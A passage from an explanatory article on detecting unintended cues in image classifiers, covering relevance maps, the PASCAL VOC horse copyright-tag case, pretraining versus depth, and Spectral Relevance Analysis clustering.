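Only the warned participants who saw concept scores rejected the classifier that relied on the cue. These scores measure how strongly a class depends on a concept, such as a tag, that somebody has already specified with example images. Maps made people more cautious about the reliant classifier, lowering its median rating from 4 with predictions alone to 3. People who saw maps were not harsher overall, since both groups gave the normal classifier a median of 4. However, a 3 is the middle of the scale, not a rejection, and in the warned group the maps' effect on ratings of the reliant classifier was not statistically significant.

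This study did not include LRP. Adebayo and colleagues cite an earlier user study by Alqaraawi and others, in which LRP maps improved people's understanding of an image classifier but did little to help them predict its output on new images. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, proposes another way to score explanation methods when the user does not know the cue, and argues that some may be effective.

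### A feature can be useful without predicting the label

Even a correct relevance map can be misleading. Suppose the seed merchant, whose classifier distinguishes clover from vetch, has now photographed every seed on the same kind of tray. Clover seeds are lighter than vetch seeds, but the lamp in his laboratory varies in brightness. A seed's brightness in the photograph therefore depends on both its colour and the lamp, while the tray's brightness depends only on the lamp.

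Call the brightness of the seed *x*₁ and the brightness of the tray *x*₂. In symbols,

$$x_1 = \text{signal} + \text{noise}, \qquad x_2 = \text{noise}$$

where the signal is the seed's colour and the noise is the lamp. The best classifier computes *x*₁ − *x*₂, which cancels the lamp and leaves the colour.

| Seed (signal) | Lamp (noise) | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *x*₁ − *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clover (+1) | Bright (+1) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
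| Clover (+1) | Dim (−1) | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Vetch (−1) | Bright (+1) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Vetch (−1) | Dim (−1) | −2 | −1 | −1 |

The classifier is right every time. The tray's brightness alone does not predict the species, because the tray is bright as often as it is dim for both. But in the photograph of clover under a dim lamp, the seed contributes 0 to the score and the tray contributes +1. A relevance map that reports these contributions assigns all the relevance to the tray, and the merchant could easily conclude that his old problem with tray colour has returned.

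Statisticians call a feature like the tray's brightness a suppressor variable, because a model can use it to suppress noise in another feature. *cc-Shapley* (2026) links suppressors to collider bias, in which two unrelated causes become related once their common effect is known. When *x*₁ is 0, the seed could be either species, and the lamp's brightness identifies which. So the tray helps to predict the label, but only in combination with the seed.

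An intervention test would not correct the merchant's mistake, because the output does depend on the tray. If he replaced the tray's brightness with 0 in every photograph, the scores would become 2, 0, 0 and −2, and the classifier could no longer decide on half the seeds. He needs to count the bright and dim trays for each species, which would show no association between brightness and species. He should then leave the classifier alone, since training it to ignore the tray would make it worse.

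### Do maps highlight whatever stands out?

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether relevance maps highlight a watermark because a network has learned that it predicts the label, or because the watermark is salient, meaning that it is bright and has sharp edges. They chose a watermark because of the horse photographs.

The researchers made three versions of a dataset of 9,600 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark in a fixed position, so the watermark predicted the label. In the second, half of each class had the watermark, so it did not predict the label. The third had no watermarks. The researchers trained convolutional networks on each version and tested them on all three. The table gives the chance, in percent, that a network ranks a random dog above a random cat. Guessing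 would score 50.

| Training images | Tested with watermark mostly on dogs | Tested with watermark equally on both | Tested without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark mostly on dogs | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Watermark equally on both | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| No watermark | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The networks in the top row had learned to use the watermark, since their score dropped by 13 points when the watermark stopped predicting the label. If relevance maps show what a network has learned, the watermark should stand out much more in these networks' maps.

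The researchers applied five methods, including two versions of LRP with the settings that Lapuschkin and colleagues had used in 2019. They divided the average relevance in the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. This ratio was around 1 for photographs without a watermark. Adding a watermark to the same photographs raised it to around 2, whichever dataset the network had been trained on. The watermark received the most relevance in networks whose training images had no watermarks.

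Among networks trained with watermarks, whether the test photograph contained a watermark explained 61% to 70% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had predicted the label during training explained only 2% to 3%. This second effect was in the expected direction for every method, but far too small to be useful to someone looking at a single map.

A further experiment reversed the colour code, so that 1 stood for the darkest value and 0 for the brightest. The pictures looked the same and the networks did about equally well. One version of LRP now gave the watermark's area less relevance when the watermark was present, while the other still gave it more. The lower relevance is consistent with LRP's basic rule, which multiplies each input by a weight, so a pixel coded as 0 contributes nothing, however conspicuous.

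The researchers found a similar pattern when they changed the lightness of whole images. In one version of a set of 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, they darkened half the animals and brightened half the vehicles. Networks trained on this version scored 96.8 on similar images but 64.3 when lightness no longer predicted the label. Four of the five methods gave lightness more relevance in brightened images and less in darkened ones, regardless of training. Only deconvolution, an older method related to guided backpropagation, gave the result a user would want. For the networks that had learned to use lightness, it gave lightness more relevance in both darkened and brightened images.

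This is strong evidence that a relevance map can highlight a watermark that did not predict the label in training. It is weaker evidence that the networks' outputs did not depend on the watermark, because the researchers did not measure how much each prediction changed when they added it. The networks trained without watermarks scored up to 5 points lower on test sets with watermarks, so the watermark did affect their output. Binder and colleagues argued in 2022 that regions which strongly activate the lower layers will probably contribute strongly to the output, whatever the upper layers do. A bright watermark could be such a region.

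The study also discarded the sign of the relevance. A network that had learned to associate the watermark with dogs should treat it as evidence for "dog", and a signed map might have shown this. In the 2018 experiments, randomising the weights changed the signs even though the outline of the bird remained. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one standard type of network with default settings and did not control the information in the animals themselves.

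This criticism doesn't undo the finding that the horse classifier used the tag, because the evidence also includes tests on edited photographs. The tag's salience alone also doesn't easily explain the classifier's map, because the deep network's map of the same photograph highlighted the horse. That comparison is imperfect, though, because the researchers used different LRP rules for the two classifiers.

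### What an edit adds and where it misleads

An intervention test measures the classifier's output directly, so it does not depend on the rule used to compute a relevance map. It can also cover a whole test set. The 2022 study, for example, measured how much a network relied on a tag by the share of predictions that switched. But editing the cue often changes other parts of the input too.

A classifier may never have received a photograph with a grey square over a tag in training, so its score could fall for that reason alone. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists such unrealistic alterations among the common causes of failure in occlusion maps. A blurred patch is less jarring because it keeps the colours, but Binder and colleagues concede that it still makes the image partly implausible, and that different ways of altering a region give different results. Adding a cue has the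 same problem. In the 2026 study, watermarks lowered the scores of networks that had never learned anything about them.

Some researchers remove the highlighted pixels from the training images as well and train a new classifier, so that the altered images are no longer unusual. Sixt and colleagues report that integrated gradients and guided backpropagation both did worse on this test than a random choice of pixels. However, the new classifier can use other features, so its score measures how much information about the label remains in the images, not what the original classifier relied on.

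Editing an image can also fail to reveal a cue that the classifier uses. Suppose a horse photograph has both a tag and a hurdle, and either is enough for a confident prediction. Erasing only one of them changes the prediction little, so each looks unimportant until someone erases both.

Controls help show whether an edit changed the score by removing the cue or by making the image unusual. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a deep network as one control. The edit that made the Fisher vector classifier miss the horse barely changed the deep network's output, which suggests that the edit had not simply spoiled the photograph. Another control is to erase a patch of grass the same size as the tag. If the horse score falls just as far, the tag was probably not the reason.

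## Why did one classifier use the tag while another ignored it?

The deep network was a useful control because erasing the tag hardly changed its output. It is harder to explain why the network ignored the tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues gave several reasons, one of which depends on how the Fisher vector classifier turns a photograph into numbers.

### From a photograph to 329,728 numbers

The classifier's linear model never receives the photograph itself. It receives a long list of statistics about small patches of the photograph, which software computes in six steps:

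1. The software resizes the photograph so that its longer side is at most 480 pixels, and makes a greyscale copy.
2. It describes many overlapping square patches with SIFT, a hand-designed method that records how strong the edges in a patch are and which way they run. Each patch becomes 128 numbers. An average photograph has about 69,000 patches.
3. It reduces the 128 numbers to 80 with principal component analysis, which keeps the combinations that vary most from patch to patch.
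4. It compares each patch with 256 typical kinds of patch.
5. It averages the results separately over eight areas of the image.
6. It takes the square root of each average, keeping the plus or minus sign, and scales the whole list to a standard length.

The 256 kinds of patch in step 4 come from a Gaussian mixture model, which the software fits to the training photographs without using their labels. Each kind *k* has a mean μ, a spread σ and a share π of all patches. The software also estimates how far a patch *l* belongs to each kind, as a number γ between 0 and 1. It then computes three quantities:

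$$\frac{\gamma_k - \pi_k}{\sqrt{\pi_k}}, \qquad \frac{\gamma_k}{\sqrt{\pi_k}} \cdot \frac{l - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}, \qquad \frac{\gamma_k}{\sqrt{2\pi_k}} \left( \frac{(l - \mu_k)^2}{\sigma_k^2} - 1 \right)$$

The left-hand formula measures whether the patch belongs to this kind more than an average patch does. The middle one measures how far the patch is from the kind's mean, and the right-hand one compares that distance with the usual spread.

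Suppose a single number describes each patch, and one kind of patch has a mean of 10, a spread of 2 and a share of 0.25. A patch with the value 14 that belongs entirely to this kind gives 1.5 for the share, 4 for the mean and about 4.2 for the spread.

Real patches have 80 numbers each, so the middle and right-hand formulas each give 80 results. Each kind of patch therefore has 1 + 2 × 80 = 161 numbers, and with 256 kinds of patch, each area of the image has 161 × 256 = 41,216. The eight areas are the whole image, three horizontal bands and four quarters, so the full list has 8 × 41,216 = 329,728 numbers.

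Each of the 20 class detectors then multiplies every number in the list by a weight and adds up the products. These weights are the only part of the classifier that depends on the labels.

### How the bottom left corner gets its own numbers

Averaging patches over an area discards their positions within it. If the software averaged only over the whole image, lettering in a corner would produce much the same numbers as lettering anywhere else.

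In an invented example, a photograph of a horse and a photograph of a bus each have 40,000 evenly spread patches, 400 of which contain lettering. The lettering is a copyright tag at the bottom left of the horse photograph and a destination sign at the top right of the bus photograph.

| Share of patches with lettering | Horse photograph | Bus photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 1% | 1% |
| Bottom left quarter | 4% | 0% |
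| Top right quarter | 0% | 4% |

A linear model that receives only the top row cannot use lettering to tell the two photographs apart. If the model receives separate numbers for each quarter, it can give a large positive weight to lettering at the bottom left and zero weight to lettering at the top right.

The division also makes a small tag more prominent, since its share rises from 1% of the whole image to 4% of the quarter. Taking square roots helps too. It raises 0.04 to 0.2 but leaves 1 unchanged, so small values gain on large ones. (The real numbers are not simple shares, but the square root affects them in the same way.)

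The same mechanism applies to calm water and clear sky, which can look much alike in the greyscale copy. Because the top and bottom of the image have separate numbers, a linear model can treat a smooth area at the top as evidence for an aeroplane and one at the bottom as evidence for a boat.

Lapuschkin and colleagues link the classifier's use of water and sky to this division, and suggest more cautiously that it also affected how the classifier recognized horses. They note that the division is known to make such classifiers considerably more accurate, which was a good reason to include it.

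The division explains how the Fisher vector classifier could use the tag, but not why the deep network didn't. The deep network could also learn from position, through its fully connected last layers, and it recognised some aeroplanes partly by the padding in their images.

### Depth or pretraining?

The 2015 preprint *Analyzing Classifiers* attributes the difference mainly to the network's depth. A horse's outline depends on how the patches of an image fit together, and the Fisher vector discards most of that arrangement by averaging over patches. A deep network can combine edges into larger shapes layer by layer. On this account, the Fisher vector classifier used surroundings and lettering because it could not represent the animal well.

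The preprint also attributes the difference to the network's training on many classes at once. The network's 20 class outputs share earlier layers, whereas each of the 20 Fisher vector detectors has its own weights. Filters that respond to parts of natural objects can help with many classes, but a filter for copyright text would help with only one.

The 2019 paper by Lapuschkin and colleagues emphasises pretraining instead. The network first learned the 1,000 ImageNet classes, which include zebras and sorrels (reddish-brown horses). It therefore already had filters that responded to horses, and fine-tuning mainly had to connect them to the new label, so the network had little to gain from the tag.

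These two explanations predict different results for a deep network trained from scratch on the tagged photographs. It should still ignore the tag if the original network did so because of its depth, but it might well learn to use the tag if pretraining was the reason. The original comparison included no such network. A network trained this way might also have been a poor classifier, since *Analyzing Classifiers* notes that deep networks can have trouble with small datasets without pretraining.

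### A small dataset with overlapping labels

Lapuschkin and colleagues also blame the 2007 training photographs, which were relatively few and lacked variety. When most photographs of a class look similar, a classifier can do well on them without learning anything that would work elsewhere. The small number of photographs alone is a weaker explanation. The Fisher vector classifier had 329,728 weights per class and fewer than 10,000 training photographs, so many different sets of weights could fit them, but the deep network had far more weights and still ignored the tag.

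Their remaining explanation is that some labels often occur together, such as those for chairs, sofas, dining tables, bottles and potted plants. This explains some of the reliance on surroundings, but not the difference between the two classifiers. The labels overlap at almost the same rates in the 2007 and 2012 photographs, and the network relied on the surroundings of chairs and sofas slightly more than the Fisher vector classifier did.

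Boats also fit this explanation poorly. The network often counted people on boats as evidence for a boat, as expected when two labels often occur together, but the Fisher vector classifier counted people who hid the water as evidence against a boat. Overlapping labels also can't directly explain the use of the copyright tag, because PASCAL VOC has no label for it.

### The comparison changed several things at once

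The two classifiers differed in more than depth and pretraining.

| | Fisher vector classifier | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Training photographs | PASCAL VOC 2007 | ImageNet, then PASCAL VOC 2012 |
| Length of the longer side | Up to 480 pixels | 256 pixels |
| Colour | Greyscale | Colour |
| Area used in testing | Whole photograph | Central 227 × 227 pixels after padding |
| Features | Hand-designed | Learned |

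Resolution could matter a great deal for small print. Letters 12 pixels high in the Fisher vector classifier's version of a photograph would be about 6 pixels high in the network's version. *Analyzing Classifiers* makes the same argument about sheep, saying that the texture of their wool is harder to detect at the network's lower resolution.

The cropping could also have removed part of the tag. The network's version of a portrait photograph is 256 pixels high, and the central crop removes 14 or 15 rows from the bottom, or nearly 6% of the height. A line of print at the very bottom could disappear before the network received the image, and erasing the tag would then change nothing that the network could use. In a landscape photograph, the crop removes a similar strip from the left side but only padding from the bottom.

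During fine-tuning, the network received ten versions of each photograph: four corner crops, a centre crop, and a mirror image of each crop. The corner crops could keep the tag, but mirroring moved it to the bottom right and reversed its lettering. So even if the training photographs had tags, they were a less regular cue for the network than for the Fisher vector classifier.

The largest uncertainty is whether the network's training photographs had tags. Lapuschkin and colleagues found the tags in the 2007 data, but they fine-tuned the network on 11,530 photographs from the 2012 edition. If few of the horse photographs in that edition carry the tag, using it would have barely improved the network's accuracy in training, and no explanation based on depth or pretraining would be needed. Counting the tags in the 2012 photographs would be a simple way to check.

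A cleaner comparison would change one thing at a time. For example, researchers could fine-tune the same pretrained network on the 2007 photographs, then train a second network with the same architecture from random weights, using the same photographs and crops. They could then erase the tag from every test photograph and compare how much each network's scores change.

### Other networks appeared to respond to the tag

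Two later cases suggest that neither depth nor exposure to ImageNet always prevents a network from using the tag. Bykov and colleagues used VGG16, and their maps of varied networks gave the tag a stable positive relevance. VGG16 has 16 layers with weights, twice as many as the network in the original comparison, so it should have been less likely to use the tag if depth alone offered protection.

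They trained VGG16 on the 2007 photographs, which are known to contain the tag, and resized each photograph so that its shorter side was 224 pixels long. In a 4:3 photograph, this makes the lettering about a sixth larger than it was for the original network, but still less than two-thirds of the size it was for the Fisher vector classifier. Low resolution therefore does not necessarily prevent a network from detecting the tag.

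This case is less informative about pretraining because Bykov and colleagues do not say whether the horse network started with ImageNet weights, although they say that another of their networks, which classified images of lung tissue, did. If the horse network also started with them, the result is evidence against the view that ImageNet pretraining prevents reliance on the tag. If it started with random weights, the result is what that view would predict.

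The evidence that VGG16 used the tag is also limited to relevance maps for two photographs, with no test of the effect of erasing the tag. Clark and colleagues later found that maps can highlight a watermark even when it did not help predict the label in training. For one of its two horse photographs, the 2021 follow-up, *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*, also reports high and stable relevance on the rider, which is a more natural cue than a copyright tag but still not part of the horse.

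The second case is the network from *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification*, whose heatmaps sometimes highlighted the tag. It also received ImageNet photographs during training, but only as examples of normal images to contrast with the anomalous horse photographs. Any feature common in the horse photographs and rare in ImageNet, including the tag, could therefore help it detect an anomaly.

In pretraining, a network learns to tell zebras from sorrels and tabbies from Burmese cats, which requires features of the animals. The one-class task only required detecting whether a photograph was unusual. Training on the same photographs can therefore encourage a network to learn about animals in one task and tags in another. As with VGG16, though, the evidence comes from heatmaps.

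### Changing preprocessing, pretraining and architecture on the same faces

Lapuschkin, Müller and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding and Comparing Deep Neural Networks for Age and Gender Classification*, separated some of these factors on a different problem. They used Adience, a dataset of 26,580 photographs of 2,284 people, with labels for gender and eight age groups.

They compared four network designs. CaffeNet was the one they had also fine-tuned for the horse comparison. AdienceNet was similar but had two fewer convolutional layers. GoogleNet and VGG-16 were deeper.

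The faces came in two versions. In the rotated version, software only turned each photograph until the face was roughly level. In the aligned version, it also moved the facial features towards fixed positions, which tended to stretch faces vertically. The fixed positions suited adults, so children's heads came out with unusual proportions. Networks that correctly placed some children in the 0 to 2 age group from the rotated version placed them in older groups from the aligned version. GoogleNet placed one of these children in the 8 to 13 group.

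The researchers trained CaffeNet and GoogleNet on each version, starting from either random or ImageNet weights, then tested each network on the other version. A network that relied on details produced by one kind of preprocessing should do worse on the other. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each network lost, calculated from the published scores.

| Task and training version | CaffeNet, random weights | CaffeNet, ImageNet weights | GoogleNet, random weights | GoogleNet, ImageNet weights |
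|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, aligned | 6.9 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| Gender, rotated | 3.2 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| Age, aligned | 11.8 | 6.4 | 9.7 | 6.8 |
| Age, rotated | 6.2 | 3.3 | 6.9 | 3.8 |

Pretraining reduced the loss in all eight comparisons but never removed it. These comparisons are better evidence for the effect of pretraining than the horse comparison, because each changed the starting weights while keeping the design, task and face photographs the same. They also include the CaffeNet design.

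Lapuschkin and colleagues say that ImageNet pretraining fully made up for the mismatch in networks trained on the rotated version, so that these networks did as well on the wrong version as networks without pretraining did on the right one. Their scores support this for gender, and for age with GoogleNet, but not for age with CaffeNet, which scored 48.8% on the wrong version with pretraining and 52.3% on the right version without it.

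Depth had a less consistent effect. Among networks that started from random weights, GoogleNet lost less accuracy than CaffeNet in three of the four rows of the table and more in the other. AdienceNet, which has fewer layers than CaffeNet, scored slightly higher on gender and slightly lower on age. The networks also differ in other ways, so these scores don't isolate the effect of depth.

Depth and pretraining may also work together. Pretraining made both CaffeNet and GoogleNet more accurate on gender, but on age it helped only GoogleNet and slightly reduced CaffeNet's accuracy. The researchers suggest that GoogleNet started with better ImageNet weights. On ImageNet, GoogleNet's five best guesses missed the correct class for 6.6% of photographs, compared with 19.6% for CaffeNet.

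Greater variety in the training images also helped. Networks trained on both versions of the faces did well on either version, and in almost every setting they scored higher than networks trained on only one. The combined set had twice as many images but no new people, so the networks benefited from different preprocessing of the same faces. This agrees with the view that uniform training data encourages a classifier to rely on accidental details.

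The relevance maps suggest that pretraining on ImageNet led GoogleNet to use larger parts of the face to recognise gender. When it started from random weights, it relied on isolated features, such as eyebrows and lips for women, and the nose, chin and uncovered ears for men. This evidence is weaker than the accuracy scores because it comes from example maps.

Pretraining data also mattered. The researchers compared a VGG-16 network pretrained only on ImageNet with one trained further on the ages of people in 523,051 face images from IMDb and Wikipedia. For networks then trained on both versions of the Adience faces, the further training raised age accuracy from 56.5% to 62.8%. The maps for age showed that the ImageNet-only network relied more on clothing and background. On gender, the ImageNet-only network scored slightly higher (92.6% against 92.2%).

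These results fit the explanation that pretraining works best when the earlier task requires the same features as the new one. If so, pretraining on ImageNet's zebras and sorrels would help a network recognise horses, but would be less useful for judging someone's age. But the face study included no copyright tag or similar cue, and no Fisher vector classifier. The study makes pretraining a more plausible reason why the network ignored the tag, but doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that the network's training inputs rarely included a tagged horse.

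## How are unintended cues found when nobody suspects them?

When Lapuschkin and colleagues erased the copyright tag, the deep network's output barely changed, but this tested only a cue they already knew about. They had also looked through the network's relevance maps for all 20 classes without noticing that it recognised some aeroplanes partly by the padding around the photographs. They found this later with Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which clusters the relevance maps of many examples to show the different strategies a classifier uses.

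Looking at maps one at a time is slow, and a viewer can easily miss a cue that most images lack. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag, so someone who looked at five at random would have a one-in-three chance of seeing no tag. SpRAy compares all the maps of a class, so a strategy that the classifier uses repeatedly can show up as a group of similar maps.

### From relevance maps to clusters

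Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to each class in five steps:

1. They computed an LRP map for every test photograph of the class.
2. They shrank each map to a grid of 20 by 20 cells by adding up the relevance in each cell. This gives all the maps the same shape and makes them faster to compare. Grids of 5, 10 and 50 cells a side gave similar results.
3. They linked each map to its nearest neighbours, the maps that differ from it least. The number of neighbours is the logarithm of the number of maps, or about five for a class with 200 photographs.
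4. They turned the links into a matrix called the graph Laplacian and calculated its smallest eigenvalues, which indicate how many clusters there are.
5. They assigned each map to a cluster and looked at the clusters.

The Laplacian is easiest to follow with four invented maps, each shrunk to only two cells.

| Map | Relevance in the corner | Relevance in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 |
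| 3 | 2 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 | 9 |

If each map has one neighbour, map 1 links to map 2 and map 3 links to map 4. The matrix *W* records these links, with a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 for every other pair. The matrix *D* has the number of links of each map on its diagonal, which here is always 1. The Laplacian is the difference between them:

$$L = D - W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 & 0 \\ -1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

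An eigenvalue of *L* is a number λ for which some list of values *v*, not all zero, satisfies *Lv* = λ*v*. Multiplying *L* by (1, 1, 0, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1) gives only zeros, so 0 is an eigenvalue. Multiplying *L* by (1, −1, 0, 0) or (0, 0, 1, −1) doubles the list, so 2 is also an eigenvalue. The four eigenvalues are therefore 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the two zeros mean that there are two clusters.

The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of clusters because multiplying by *L* compares each map's value with its neighbours' values. The result is zero everywhere only if linked maps have equal values. Maps in the same cluster must then share a value, but each cluster can have a different one, so each cluster contributes one zero eigenvalue.

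Real clusters usually have some links between them. If maps 2 and 3 had a weak link, with a weight of 0.1 instead of 1, the eigenvalues would be about 0, 0.1, 2 and 2.1. Only the first is exactly zero, but the second is close to it, and the large jump after the second is called the eigengap. The number of eigenvalues before the eigengap is an estimate of the number of clusters. If the link had full weight, the eigenvalues would be about 0, 0.6, 2 and 3.4, and the division into two clusters would be much less clear.

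For the real photographs, the researchers used a normalised Laplacian so they could compare classes of different sizes. To help see the clusters, they also used t-SNE, which places similar maps close together on a flat plot.

### Four ways to recognise a horse

The Fisher vector classifier's horse maps had clear gaps after the third and fourth eigenvalues. Lapuschkin and colleagues identified four strategies in the clusters:

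- detecting a horse and rider
- detecting the copyright tag in a portrait photograph
- detecting hurdles and other surroundings of riding competitions
- detecting the copyright tag in a landscape photograph

The tag probably appears in two clusters because the researchers fitted photographs of both shapes into the same square grid. A tag 120 pixels wide would cover five of the 20 columns in a photograph 480 pixels wide, but nearly seven in one 360 pixels wide. The number of clusters can therefore differ from the number of cues, and a person has to recognise that two clusters show the same tag.

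When the researchers clustered the photographs instead of the relevance maps, the largest gap between eigenvalues came after the first, which suggests a single cluster. The photographs were grouped loosely by colour and layout. A tag that covers four of the 400 cells makes up 1% of a shrunken photograph, so two tagged photographs with different backgrounds can look very different. In the Fisher classifier's maps of the same photographs, those four cells can hold most of the relevance, which makes the maps similar. The deep network's horse maps also formed a single cluster, as one would expect if the network ignored the tag.

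The researchers already knew about the tag and the hurdles, so the horse result shows that SpRAy can recover known cues. The aeroplane padding is better evidence that SpRAy can find unknown ones.

SpRAy can also help researchers decide which classes to inspect. Lapuschkin and colleagues ranked the 20 classes by their second-smallest eigenvalue, since a low value suggests separate clusters. For the Fisher classifier, horses (the class with the tag cue) came first and boats (the class with the water cue) second, with a noticeable gap before cars. Comparing the two classifiers' average precision (AP) instead made birds, dogs and sheep stand out, but not horses, boats or aeroplanes.

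The researchers could see the Fisher classifier's reliance on clear sky in aeroplane photographs when they closely inspected the t-SNE plot, but it was less apparent in the eigenvalues.

### Did the deep network use the hurdles?

Splitting the horse photographs by whether they showed a hurdle, as described earlier, suggested that the deep network relied on hurdles, although its maps highlighted the horse and rider. The researchers took this kind of test from an earlier comparison of image recognition in humans, monkeys and neural networks. They also sorted the photographs by brightness, object size and pose.

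The shape of the box around each horse gave an estimate of its pose, and the network found every horse in the group with the tallest, narrowest boxes. Hurdles tend to appear in these front views of horses.

A hypothetical set of 150 horse photographs shows how large the resulting error could be. Suppose a network ignores hurdles and finds every horse seen from the front, but only 80% of those seen from other angles.

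| | Front view | Other views | Horses found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurdle | 40 | 10 | 48 of 50 (96%) |
| No hurdle | 10 | 90 | 82 of 100 (82%) |

Recall is 14 points higher in photographs with a hurdle, even though the hurdle has no effect. Someone who knew only the recall figures could easily conclude that the network had learned to recognise hurdles. Comparing photographs with the same view would correct the mistake, but only if the person had thought to record the view.

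Lapuschkin and colleagues conclude that sorting photographs this way can help check a feature someone has already identified, but may not be enough to identify one. Erasing the hurdles from the photographs would test more directly whether the network used them.

### Cues that do not form a cluster

SpRAy works best when a cue produces similar maps in many images. If a tag's corner varied between images, the relevance would fall in different cells, so the maps might not be neighbours. A very rare cue can also fail to form a separate cluster. If only three of 200 photographs had a tag and each map linked to five neighbours, every tagged map would have at least three links to untagged ones.

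A cue can also be missed because it is too common. If every horse photograph had the same tag in the same place, the maps could form one cluster, with no gap to attract attention. A single cluster means that the classifier treats the photographs similarly, possibly because it uses the same unintended cue in all of them.

The clusters also depend on the quality of the maps. Clark and colleagues found that maps can highlight a watermark that did not predict the label in training, so SpRAy could group images by a conspicuous mark that hardly affects the output. Any cue that SpRAy suggests therefore still needs an intervention test.

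Finally, someone has to interpret the clusters. Lapuschkin and colleagues call SpRAy semi-automated, which is more accurate than their statement that it summarises the classifier's strategies "without any human interaction". The algorithm can separate hurdles from horses, but it has no information about which of them the classifier is supposed to recognise.

### Clustering relevance inside the network

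Some cues occupy the same pixels, such as the colour and texture of a tissue sample, so a pixel-level relevance map cannot separate them. Researchers can instead stop the backward pass at an internal layer and cluster the relevance scores there. In a convolutional network, each filter produces its own channel of outputs, and colour and texture may activate different channels. Averaging the scores within each channel can also give a cue a similar pattern wherever it appears in the image.

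*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* cites work by Anders and others, first released as *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), as part of the evidence that later layers separate such concepts better. The reproducibility study also measured how well this form of SpRAy identifies the images that contain a cue.

The study used five image collections, each with two classes and a known unintended cue. For four of them, the researchers made a symmetric and an asymmetric version with 1,000 images each. In the symmetric version, 98% of the images in each class followed the pattern, such as a bright background in one class and a dark one in the other. The remaining ten images in each class broke it. In the asymmetric version, only one class had a strong pattern, with ten exceptions, while the cue was evenly split in the other class. In the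 fifth collection, of ovarian follicles, follicle size was naturally linked to growth stage.

The exceptions show whether a classifier has learned the intended feature. The table gives the number of exceptions SpRAy identified, calculated from the published group sizes and percentages.

| Images and unintended cue | Exceptions | Images flagged as exceptions | Correctly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
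| Squares, background brightness (symmetric) | 20 | 21 | 19 |
| Squares, background brightness (asymmetric) | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Smiling faces, watermark opacity (symmetric) | 20 | 42 | 13 |
| Tissue, colour from different hospitals (symmetric, one class only) | 10 | 11 | 8 |
| Tissue, colour from different hospitals (asymmetric) | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Follicles, size | 239 | 237 | 162 |

The method worked well when the cue was the brightness of a plain background. When the cue was a watermark, it found 13 of the 20 exceptions but also flagged 29 ordinary images. The researchers obtained no usable labels for the asymmetric version of the smiling faces, for one class of the symmetric tissue images, or for either version of a task in which gender was the cue for blond hair. They obtained complete labels for five of the nine datasets.

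The poor result for the watermark surprised the researchers, since detecting a copyright tag had been one of the original demonstrations of SpRAy. However, every face had a watermark and only its opacity varied, which is a harder problem than separating photographs with a tag from those without. They also suggest that ten exceptions may have been too few and too varied to form a consistent group.

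These figures probably overstate what SpRAy would achieve with an unknown cue. The researchers knew what they were looking for and tried many settings until the clusters matched it. The best layer also varied between datasets. For the squares, an intermediate layer separated bright from dark backgrounds more clearly than a layer near the output, but the researchers needed one of the last layers for most of the other datasets. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so they drew the boundaries by hand on two-dimensional plots. They doubt that someone who did not know the cue could reproduce the results.

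In two cases, SpRAy grouped images by features the researchers had not planned. It grouped tissue images that had a black bar across part of the picture, and in the symmetric dataset all of these images belonged to the same class. In the blond hair task, the clusters often followed background colour instead of gender. The researchers count both cases as failures because SpRAy missed the cue they were studying. The cases also suggest that SpRAy may help find unsuspected cues, although nobody tested whether the networks' outputs depended on the bar or the background.

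The researchers also found that some clear heatmaps of faces led to poor clusters, while less clear heatmaps of the squares led to good ones. They suggest that, for clustering, the maps need to be consistent within a group and different between groups, whether or not a person can read them.

### Concepts and altered images

SpRAy normally assigns each image to one cluster, but a classifier can use both a horse and a tag in the same photograph. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) instead divides the relevance of each prediction among several subspaces, which are groups of directions in a layer's activations, so a single image can have relevance in more than one.

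The researchers identified one subspace that corresponded to an unintended reliance on Chinese characters. When they ranked images by its relevance, a randomly chosen image affected by the cue ranked above an unaffected one about 91% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This figure measures how well the subspace separates the images once someone has recognised what it represents. The separation was incomplete because subspaces linked to unintended cues still contained some relevance from other features.

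Another approach is to make a counterfactual, a slightly altered image that changes the classifier's decision. The reproducibility study describes a network that had learned to associate smiles with a bold watermark. The counterfactual that changed its prediction from "not smiling" to "smiling" had a bolder watermark and the same mouth. A user who compares the two images can see the cue without having suspected it.

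The program in this study used an image generator to keep its alterations realistic, because tiny changes that look like noise can also reverse a network's decision without revealing anything useful. It could also make several counterfactuals for one image, blocking changes it had already used so that later ones might reveal other cues. The study does not report how often people would notice an unknown cue this way.

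Concepts can also come from the images instead of the network's internal layers. Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, describe each image as a combination of elements from a dictionary, such as short strokes or patterns of stripes. They then divide the relevance of each pixel among the elements that produced it:

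$$R_j = \sum_i \frac{\alpha_j d_{ji}}{x_i} R_i$$

Here *x* is the value of pixel *i*, *d* is the value of element *j* at that pixel, and α is the amount of that element in the image. Suppose a pixel has a value of 10, with 8 from a stripe and 2 from a pen stroke. If the pixel's relevance is 5, the stripe's share is 4 and the stroke's share is 1. The relevance of each element is the sum of its shares over all the pixels.

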